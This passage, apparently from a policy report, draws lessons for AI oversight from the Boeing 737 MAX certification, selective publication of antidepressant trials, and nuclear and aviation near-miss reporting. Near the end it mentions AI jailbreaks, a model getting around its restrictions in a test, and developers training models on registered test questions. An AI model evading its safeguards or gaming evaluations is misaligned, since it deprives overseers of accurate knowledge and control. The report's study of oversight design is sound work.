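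Boeing had evidence against the assumption. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents recorded this between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, airlines or pilots. Boeing replied that the rules did not require it to share the documents.

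The FAA's own guidance was also weak. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds, and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the fault. The FAA could have learned this without Boeing's help, but only Boeing had a test showing that the assumption could fail for MCAS in particular.

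Boeing also assumed that pilots would fully correct the tail after each activation, and that several activations would therefore be no worse than one. On Lion Air flight 610, the first MAX to crash, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

### Manuals and training without MCAS

Pilots who know about a system may recognise its failure sooner, so manuals and training could have made up for some of the weakness in the design. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Because MCAS was not in the manual, the FAA board that evaluated pilot training was not fully aware of the system and could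 not properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

Boeing stood to lose money if the FAA demanded more training. Under a 2011 contract, it would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the previous 737 needed simulator sessions to fly the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and held options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with this one customer. The FAA instead approved a computer course that it expected to take about two hours.

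Boeing maintained after the first crash that leaving MCAS out of the training manual had been reasonable. This position has some merit, because pilots could stop the tail without knowing why it was moving. On 28 October 2018, MCAS activated on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta after a mechanic had fitted a faulty sensor. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the movement and told the crew to cut power to the tail with two switches. They landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log, but not the use of the switches. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without that information or a third pilot to help, and it crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

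Boeing had also promised an alert that would tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed, but more than 80% of the MAX fleet lacked a working alert. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the crash. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as though it worked.

### The directive and the second crash

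On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the tail moved without their command. The directive did not mention MCAS. FAA staff had included a reference to it in a draft but then deleted it. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days later, after they asked about it.

In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. Boeing told the FAA the same month that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign. The FAA found no breach of its regulations. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, saying it lacked the data to justify grounding them.

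The FAA now had much of the information it had lacked during certification, but pilots and passengers did not know about the estimate. Even the FAA's head of aviation safety told House investigators a year later that he was unfamiliar with the details of the estimate. The way the FAA expressed the risk may have made it seem less urgent. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over, say, 30 years would mean one every two years, which could suggest there was time to finish a repair. On 10 March 2019, less than five months after the first crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

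### What the 2020 law changed

Before the MAX returned to service, the FAA appointed a board of independent safety, system and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Congress then changed the certification system with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020.

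The Act requires manufacturers of large passenger aircraft to give the FAA safety-critical information, including how any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command works and how it can fail. Manuals must also describe these systems. Manufacturers must disclose conditions they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and report later changes that materially alter what they told the FAA. These duties would have covered MCAS, its redesign and probably the ten-second test, so Boeing could no longer argue that it had not been required to disclose them.

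The Act also bars a manufacturer's supervisors from interfering with employees who act for the FAA, and protects those employees' right to speak directly to FAA staff. The FAA must approve new appointees. It must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour, such as how quickly pilots will react, before delegating its findings on critical design features.

Disclosure still depends on the manufacturer recognising that a fact is important. An engineer may not report a change if they believe, as Boeing's engineers did, that it leaves the worst case unaffected. The FAA therefore needs to examine some designs closely even when it finds no problems in the paperwork.

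### Oversight of Boeing since the reform

The Act created an expert panel to review manufacturers' safety culture and their treatment of staff who act for the FAA. The panel's February 2024 report on Boeing described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised its unit of staff who act for the FAA, which reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Employees' legal right to contact the regulator is less useful when their pay depends on managers who have to meet delivery deadlines.

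However, the FAA has taken delegated work back. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and did the checks itself. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates in alternate weeks, with FAA staff issuing them in the other weeks. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own, but it requires the FAA to keep enough inspectors to do half of the work.

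The criminal case against Boeing produced less outside scrutiny than once seemed likely. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted one of those pilots, the only person charged, in 2022. The Justice Department later accused Boeing of breaching the agreement, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024. The department then negotiated an agreement without a guilty plea, under which Boeing would choose and hire a consultant to assess its compliance. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 at the department's request, but criticised the agreement for failing to secure enough accountability.

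### What carries over to AI developers

AI developers also assess their own products and employ many of the people who understand those products best. The argument from expertise and staff numbers applies to AI too, probably with more force, because a government office would struggle to match a leading developer's knowledge of its model. Employees who assess AI models likewise need protection and a way to contact the regulator without going through a manager.

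When developers retrain an AI model or connect it to different systems after testing, the safety assessment describes an earlier version, as Boeing's did after the redesign of MCAS. AI regulation could adopt the Act's requirement to report material changes, although a regulator would have to define "material" for systems that change much more often than an aircraft. AI developers also rely on people to catch errors, for instance when an employee must approve an AI agent's actions. The ten-second test is a reason to measure how well ordinary users catch errors when they are busy and do not expect a fault.

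The legal relationship between Boeing and the FAA is harder to copy for AI. Boeing's representatives applied FAA rules, and the FAA could withhold the certificate or take back a task it had delegated. A frontier developer that tests a model under its own safety framework is not acting for a regulator, and in most cases no regulator has to approve the model before release. Calling this testing "delegation" would suggest more public control than exists.

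Aviation regulators can also use decades of crash statistics to judge whether delegation works, though even these did not reveal the danger of MCAS in advance. AI has no comparable record, so a regulator that delegated the assessment of AI models would have to repeat a sample of the tests itself to find out whether the developers' results were reliable.

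## Drug trials and the results that were not published

Boeing's employees knew things about the 737 MAX that the regulator did not, whereas with antidepressants the regulator had information that doctors lacked. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw both the good and the bad trial results for the antidepressants it approved between 1987 and 2004. Doctors relied on medical journals, where most of the unfavourable trials were either unpublished or reported as successes.

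Researchers had long suspected selective reporting of this kind. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named it the "file drawer problem" in 1979 (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*). In his worst case, journals would print only the 5% of studies that had found an effect by chance, while the other 95% stayed in researchers' drawers. The problem was hard to measure because measuring it required the unpublished results.

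### What the FDA knew and what journals printed

The FDA had those results because companies needed its approval. A company had to register with the FDA every trial it intended to use to support an application, and set out in advance how it would collect and analyse the data. It then had to report the results of the planned analysis and give FDA statisticians the raw data to check. A company therefore could not try several analyses and show the FDA only the most favourable one.

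Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles on those trials. The trials covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. For the eight older drugs, they used paper copies of the reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom of information law. They searched for an article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they could not find one.

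| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, leaving about 31% unpublished. Of the published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive, but the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

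The 11 trials in the fourth column show a subtler kind of selective reporting. In each, the drug had not clearly beaten placebo on the main outcome the company had chosen in advance, but the article emphasised a different, favourable result. Two articles reported the planned outcome less prominently, and nine left it out, so even a careful reader of those nine could not have noticed the switch.

Turner and colleagues also calculated the drugs' apparent benefit as an effect size, which is the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the spread of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the full FDA data, so the journals inflated the effect by about 32%. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The FDA's own figures for the published trials alone averaged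 0.37, which suggests that a little over half of the inflation came from leaving out unpublished trials and the rest from how journals reported the published ones.

All 12 drugs worked better than placebo when Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials. They could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They had also excluded pooled articles, which cover several trials at once. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that only nine were completely unpublished and that another 23 had appeared only in pooled articles. One trial appeared in 44 such articles and another in 36. But only 12% of the pooled articles examined whether the drug beat placebo, which the trials were designed to test. Although these trials were in print, a doctor would still have struggled to find out that they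 had failed.

Antidepressants are the best-measured example of reporting bias, but the narrative review *Reporting bias in medical research* found it in 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments.

### Why a wrong effect size leads to wrong decisions

A doctor who prescribes a drug accepts some side effects in return for an expected benefit. Suppose that patients' scores on a depression scale have a standard deviation of 8 points, and that a guideline panel considers a drug's side effects acceptable if it improves the score by at least 3 points more than placebo. The journals' effect size of 0.41 implies a benefit of 3.3 points, so the panel would recommend the drug. The FDA's figure of 0.31, based on the full data, implies only 2.5 points, so the panel would not recommend it.

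Most guidelines recommended antidepressants as a first-line treatment for major depression, according to *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*. That advice may have been right even with the smaller effect, but the guideline writers had judged the drugs using inflated figures.

Comparisons between drugs were unreliable too. If two drugs both had a true effect of 0.30, and journals inflated one by 11% and the other by 69%, doctors would read 0.33 for the first and 0.51 for the second. They would probably prefer the second, even if it had worse side effects.

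The error also affects new research. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Researchers who planned a trial around an effect size of 0.41 when the true figure was 0.31 would recruit only 57% of the patients they needed, and might well miss a real benefit.

Turner and colleagues measured only benefits, but they cited earlier evidence that safety results had also been published selectively, for the painkiller Vioxx and for some antidepressants given to children. Where both kinds of results are published selectively, doctors overestimate a drug's benefit and underestimate its harm.

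### Registration, posted results and published files

The first remedy is to register a trial before it begins. The company or institution responsible for the trial, called the sponsor, records its design and main outcome in an open database. Registration requirements were introduced from 2005 onward. Registration lets outsiders see that a trial exists even if nobody publishes it, and compare the outcome reported in an article with the one the sponsor had planned. But it does not reveal the result, and a change of outcome goes unnoticed unless someone makes that comparison.

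The second remedy is to make sponsors post results. The FDA Amendments Act, a US law of 2007, requires sponsors of many trials to submit results to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The submission includes tables on participants, the main and secondary outcomes, and adverse events (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*). The requirement covers negative results and applies even if the product is never approved (National Law Review, 2026, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*). Because sponsors post the results themselves, they can no longer cite a journal's lack of interest as a reason for withholding them.

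The law exempts the earliest drug trials, known as Phase 1. It does not regulate how sponsors design trials or require journal articles to be corrected. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* followed 105 antidepressant trials, of which the FDA had judged 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of those 52, ten of them as positive. Another five of the 25 had abstracts that called the treatment effective when the results did not support this. A doctor who read only the abstract would be misled even if the registry had the correct results.

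The third remedy is for the regulator to publish what it receives. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, adopted a policy in 2014 of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit for approval. These reports describe a trial's methods and analysis in far more detail than a registry table, so outside researchers can check the company's reasoning. But they cover only the trials in an application, and publishing them takes staff time. The agency suspended publication for most drugs in 2018, before it moved from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it in 2023.

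The FDA also published more than 200 of its rejection letters in July 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*. An analyst told BioSpace that companies can no longer easily misrepresent why the FDA rejected a drug, because the letter would contradict them.

### How many sponsors complied

US officials did not publish the detailed rules for the 2007 law until 2016, and the first results under them were due in January 2018. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked every trial they could identify as due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (40.9%). Including late reports, they had reported results for 63.8%, leaving 1,523 trials with none. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

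Companies reported results on time more often than universities and public bodies. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues estimated that the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry as for sponsors outside industry and government. The US government's own trials had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. The pattern was similar in France, where sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 but only 21% of public-sector ones, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

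Much of the missing information is probably due to neglect. The campaign group TranspariMED argues in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* that academics seldom conceal results deliberately, but that reporting a failed treatment does little for their careers. Deliberate concealment may be more common among companies that miss the reporting deadline. DeVito and colleagues found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if a company had sponsored them.

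Despite this patchy compliance, journals now report antidepressant trials more accurately. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the earlier comparison for 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's judgement. They did the same for 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. The effect size in the journals was 0.29, about 21% higher than the 0.24 in the FDA's data.

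The new rules may not explain all of the improvement. The newer trials were about three times as large, and four drugs are a small sample. Five of the eight negative trials that journals failed to report accurately were of one drug, vilazodone. Journals published its two positive trials but none of these five. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues list public registry numbers only for the two positive trials, so a doctor who searched the registry would probably not have known that the other five existed.

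### Enforcement in 2026

The FDA said in April 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. On 30 March it had written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. Both figures are lower than the 36% that DeVito and colleagues found in 2019, although the methods differ. Results seem to be published more often for studies that the FDA orders when it approves a drug. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in July 2026 that sponsors had published the vast majority of results from completed studies of this kind.

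The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, but only if the sponsor fails to correct the problem within 30 days of a formal notice. By July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions listed eight such notices since 2021 and no fines. The agency sent two more notices in October, to the companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

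These rules give sponsors little reason to meet the deadline. A sponsor that ignores it, waits for a formal notice and then posts its results within 30 days pays nothing. Unlike Volkswagen's cheating, an overdue trial is easy to detect, since anyone can look it up on the registry, but the penalty is weak. Formal notices do work when the FDA sends them. The campaign group UAEM, writing when the FDA had sent only five, called them highly successful in producing the missing results.

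The FDA told Undark magazine that it had chosen automated emails to make the most of its existing resources, since formal action requires a review of each case. TranspariMED blames the way the law was written, because FDA staff have to search a trial's files to find out whether the law covers it. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania, however, told the New York Times that the agency should "just drop the hammer" and impose fines.

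### Trade secrets and patients' privacy

Companies object to publishing trial reports because, they say, the reports contain commercially valuable information and detailed data could identify patients. The US results law largely avoids the privacy problem by requiring summary tables instead of individual patients' records. The European Medicines Agency publishes fuller reports, but companies must anonymise them and can propose redactions, which the agency can refuse.

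The European Union's highest court considered the commercial objection in *PTC Therapeutics International v European Medicines Agency* (2020). PTC wanted to stop the agency from releasing a trial report on PTC's muscular dystrophy drug to someone who had requested it. The court refused to presume that such reports are confidential as a whole. A company must identify specific passages and explain how releasing them would harm it. AI developers also cite trade secrets. The same rule would make it harder for them to withhold a bad test score on the ground that the report also describes the model's architecture.

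A federal court in New York also ruled on the scope of the results law in *Seife v. HHS* (2020). After the ruling, some trial records that had counted as compliant no longer did, according to Certara's *New FDA Guidance on Penalties Relating to ClinicalTrials.gov*.

Confidentiality still limits outside checks. ClinicalTrials.gov does not reveal whether a trial is part of an application for a new drug, which sometimes determines whether the law applies. DeVito and colleagues left such trials out of their count to avoid wrongly accusing anyone. A sponsor could therefore break the law without any outsider being able to show it.

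### Registering AI evaluations in advance

If an AI developer's model report describes 12 safety tests that the model passed, readers need to know whether the developer ran 12 tests or 24. Doctors who read the antidepressant literature did not know how many trials companies had run. Turner and colleagues could find out only because the FDA had a list of trials that companies had compiled before anyone knew the results.

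Such a list would also weaken the incentive Dye identified for firms to stay silent. If a public list showed that a firm had tested its system and published nothing, customers would no longer mistake it for a firm that had not run tests, and would infer that the result was bad.

Several recent proposals would have AI evaluators commit in advance to how they will run or interpret their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires a model report to state what results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered that interpretation beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. Registering it makes it harder for the developer to decide after a bad result that the test did not matter. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether evaluators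 published a verifiable plan before they built the test, including how they would choose tasks and what access to the model they would have.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) used preregistration to test language models that had not yet been released. P-hacking means trying many analyses until one gives the desired result, which is easy when a researcher can switch between models and settings. The study first ran 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered the full protocol, along with rules for which future models would count, and then applied it to six models released later. Because those models were not yet available, nobody could have adjusted the protocol to suit them. This works well for outside researchers, but a developer can test its own model long before release.

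*Reproducibility* (2025) considers compulsory registration viable for AI research, but notes that publication venues do not currently require it and would have to agree. It also acknowledges that registration can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress.

These proposals mostly concern the plan for a particular evaluation. None would by itself give an overseer a complete list of a developer's tests, and a requirement to provide one would be harder to enforce than in medicine. A drug trial needs hundreds of patients and the doctors who treat them, so many people know it took place. An AI developer can run a test privately in an afternoon and register it only if the model passes. An overseer would need access to the company's computing logs, or staff willing to report unregistered tests, to know that the register was complete.

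A fully public register would also create a risk that drug registries do not. A developer could train a model on test questions from the register, much as Volkswagen exploited the published emissions test. Registering the plan with a third party, as STREAM allows, would fix the date and the pass mark without making the questions public.

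## Near misses in nuclear power and aviation, and how firms came to share them

Near misses are unplanned, so a registry can't list them before the outcome is known, as it can with drug trials. When an operator makes a mistake and recovers, there may be no damage to alert an outsider. In the 1970s, the American nuclear and airline industries each had a near miss that closely resembled a later disaster. In both industries some people had understood the danger, but the crews who next faced it had not heard about it.

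### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the system held. With the valve open, water rose in the tank even though the system was losing water. The operators apparently trusted the level and interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding water. They were lucky that the reactor was at only 9% power and that a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes.

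The reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, one of the supplier's senior engineers warned in a memo that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions (President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979). An NRC official pointed out the likely error in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, also analysed the misleading water level and sent his work to the supplier and the NRC. Nobody told the other utilities. Valves of this kind had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not informed its customers.

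On 28 March 1979 the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A control-room light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators worried that the pressuriser was filling up and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for over two hours, much of the reactor core was uncovered for long periods, and the fuel was severely damaged. The Commission found that the pumps would have prevented the damage, even with the valve open, if the operators had left them running.

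The regulator had as much warning as the supplier did. The other utilities and their operators, who could have used the information at once, did not have it. The Commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety issues but did not resolve them or pass the lessons to those who most needed them.

A utility could not learn about rare faults on its own. If a fault occurs once in every 50 years of a reactor's operation, a utility with one reactor may never see it. Across the 72 reactors operating in the United States in 1979, the same fault would occur about every eight months.

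### The approach to Dulles

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood the controller's clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United had recently set up an internal programme for reporting such events, so the crew reported it and the company warned its other pilots. The industry had no established way to warn other airlines.

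Six weeks later, on 1 December, a controller cleared TWA flight 514 for the same approach. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet, an altitude the chart gave for a later part of the route. Controllers thought the pilots were responsible for staying above the hills until the aircraft reached that part. The aircraft hit the ridge, and all 92 people on board died. United's programme had worked as intended, but it covered only United's pilots.

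### Why pilots report to NASA

The FAA launched a national reporting programme in May 1975. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA could also suspend their licences. The agency therefore asked NASA, which has aviation expertise but no power over pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. It takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and has recently received around 100,000 a year.

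The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. After reading the report, analysts may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it without keeping a copy, so nobody can ask the reporter for more detail later. Analysts also remove or generalize other details that might identify someone, such as the airline and the exact time, before the report enters a public database. If a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it, but it cannot order a correction.

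The FAA also offers a safe harbour to people who report within ten days. The protection has limits.

| What happened | How the FAA and NASA treat it |
|---|---|
| An accidental breach of the rules | The FAA may record a violation, but does not fine the person or suspend the licence |
| A deliberate breach | The FAA can impose a penalty, but cannot use the report as evidence |
| A breach that shows the person is not competent to fly | The FAA can act against the licence, again without using the report |
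| An accidental breach within five years of an earlier proven violation | The report stays confidential, but the penalty can apply |
| An accident | NASA passes the report, with the name, to the FAA and accident investigators |
| A crime | NASA passes the report, with the name, to the FAA and the Justice Department |

Suppose a pilot makes a mistake that carries a 60-day suspension, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will find out. The expected suspension is three days if the pilot stays silent and 60 if the pilot confesses without protection, so a self-interested pilot says nothing. Under the safe harbour, reporting takes only the time needed to fill in the form, and it removes the risk of suspension, so pilots treat a report as a kind of insurance. But immunity gives pilots a reason to report only if they might otherwise be punished, so a regulator that rarely punishes anyone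 has little to offer in exchange for information.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

Nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. All US nuclear operators belong to it. One of its first tasks was to fix the failure that followed the 1977 event. Its staff screen reports of faults and errors from every plant, pick out those that could lead to something worse, and send all operators an analysis with recommendations. Its inspectors later check whether each plant has acted on them, which provides some of the closure the Commission found missing.

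The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant about every two years. A team that includes staff on loan from other utilities spends around two weeks at the plant, watching people work and interviewing them. It then discusses its findings with the company's senior managers, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Utilities do not publish the ratings, but according to Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), their chief executives see one another's at a private annual meeting, and none of them wants to be ranked last.

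Utilities face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Since 1975, US law has also required reactor owners to share the cost of a serious accident at any plant if the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. A well-run utility therefore has a direct financial interest in how well other utilities run their plants.

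The NRC, unlike INPO, can close a plant. It began stationing its own inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the accident. Most sites have at least two of these resident inspectors, who can enter the plant unannounced and read its records. The NRC moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Operators must also report significant events to the NRC, generally within 60 days. The NRC publishes these reports, while INPO's judgement of the plant stays confidential.

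The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needs a regulator behind it. According to Rees, INPO pressed the plant's owner for years to improve, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure had much more effect once the plant was losing money every day it stayed closed. INPO took its criticisms to the company's board, and the two top executives left in early 1988.

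### Better safety records, and two failures

US reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over a similar period, the reactors' output rose from under 60% of capacity to about 90%. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because over the same years the NRC tightened its rules, operators trained on better simulators, and competition in electricity markets made lost output more expensive.

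Aviation has the same problem. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, which directly addressed this kind of accident. The number of reports NASA receives does not measure safety either, because it depends on how willing people are to report. NASA cautions users that the reports are voluntary and mostly unverified, so they cannot show how often a hazard occurs. They are most useful for showing that a hazard exists.

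In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the 1977 near miss, found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressure. By then INPO had been inspecting the plant for more than two decades, and NRC inspectors worked on site.

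The NRC had warned all such plants about this type of corrosion in 1988, so a lack of sharing between plants does not explain the failure. Workers had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000, and the plant's air filters kept clogging. In late 2001 the NRC wanted plants at risk of cracks in this area to inspect for them by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. The owner, FirstEnergy, later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about past inspections, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million.

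Tokyo Electric's deception lasted longer. In August 2002 the company admitted that its staff had falsified inspection records at three nuclear plants since the 1980s, in some cases to hide cracks. It belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which carries out peer reviews like INPO's in other countries, but a company that invites its peers to visit can still decide which records they see. The deception came to light because an inspector who had worked for a contractor wrote to the Japanese government in 2000. Officials disclosed his identity to Tokyo Electric, denying him the confidentiality that NASA gives pilots, and the matter took two years to become public.

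### Who can check a confidential system

The case for secrecy is that people describe their mistakes more fully when what they say will not end up in court or a newspaper. INPO wants a plant's staff to point out weaknesses that INPO's inspectors might miss. If the ratings were public, a utility would have reason to argue over every criticism, and INPO might soften its findings to protect the company's share price. Insurers and chief executives can act on the ratings even if they are not published.

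People who live near a nuclear plant cannot read the safety reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked the NRC for reports that INPO had provided voluntarily. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO did not normally release such reports to the public. The court reasoned that disclosure might cause companies to stop volunteering information. That may well be right, but withholding the reports means residents have to trust that INPO is strict, even though INPO depends on the companies it inspects for funding.

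NASA's system largely avoids this dilemma because the public can read what happened without knowing who was involved. Removing names works less well in an industry with few firms, and in this respect AI developers are more like nuclear utilities than pilots. A reader could not easily guess which pilot made a faulty approach to a large airport, but a report about an unusual AI training run might identify the developer even without a name.

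### What AI developers share with each other

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, signed an agreement to share safety information. There are six of them, which Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed in testimony to Congress as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* restricted sharing to member firms and described three categories of information:

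- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities of concern, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. For instance, they can test their own models against a jailbreak that a rival has shared, or add it to their monitoring systems, but they may not use the information to make a more competitive product. The restriction matters because a description of a dangerous capability may also reveal how advanced a rival's model is.

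The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used shared material to develop tests and guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. It reports that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but does not publish how many items members shared, how quickly, or which companies contributed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six companies take part equally or one supplies most of the material.

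None of the three categories explicitly covers near misses. A model that got around its restrictions in a test might count as a vulnerability or a sign of autonomy, but the company would have to make that judgment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. The Forum warns that if the law required companies to report too many minor events, officials might miss the serious ones. NASA handles around 100,000 reports a year because it has analysts to sort them, so how many reports officials can handle depends partly on staffing.

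The Forum also wants rules under which sharing information with other companies does not itself trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would otherwise share less. Nuclear power similarly separates sharing among companies from reporting to the regulator, but its operators must report significant events to the NRC whatever they tell INPO. If AI developers have no such duty, this separation could leave the regulator knowing less about a company than its competitors do.

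Governments are not part of the exchange. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners", along with a wider arrangement for other AI companies. Developers can brief officials voluntarily in the meantime. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers report near misses to government bodies, to one another and to independent experts, who would advise officials on what the reports meant. The Forum's agreement implements only the exchange between developers, and it covers a narrower range of information than they proposed.

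### Newer pledges to report and warn

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a separate standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its functions would include accrediting auditors and setting rules for how developers report safety incidents, according to 李's Chinese summary of that story, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. By contrast, INPO's reviews had force partly because every US nuclear operator belonged.

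Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and six countries signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, under which the companies agreed to give governments early warnings and allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

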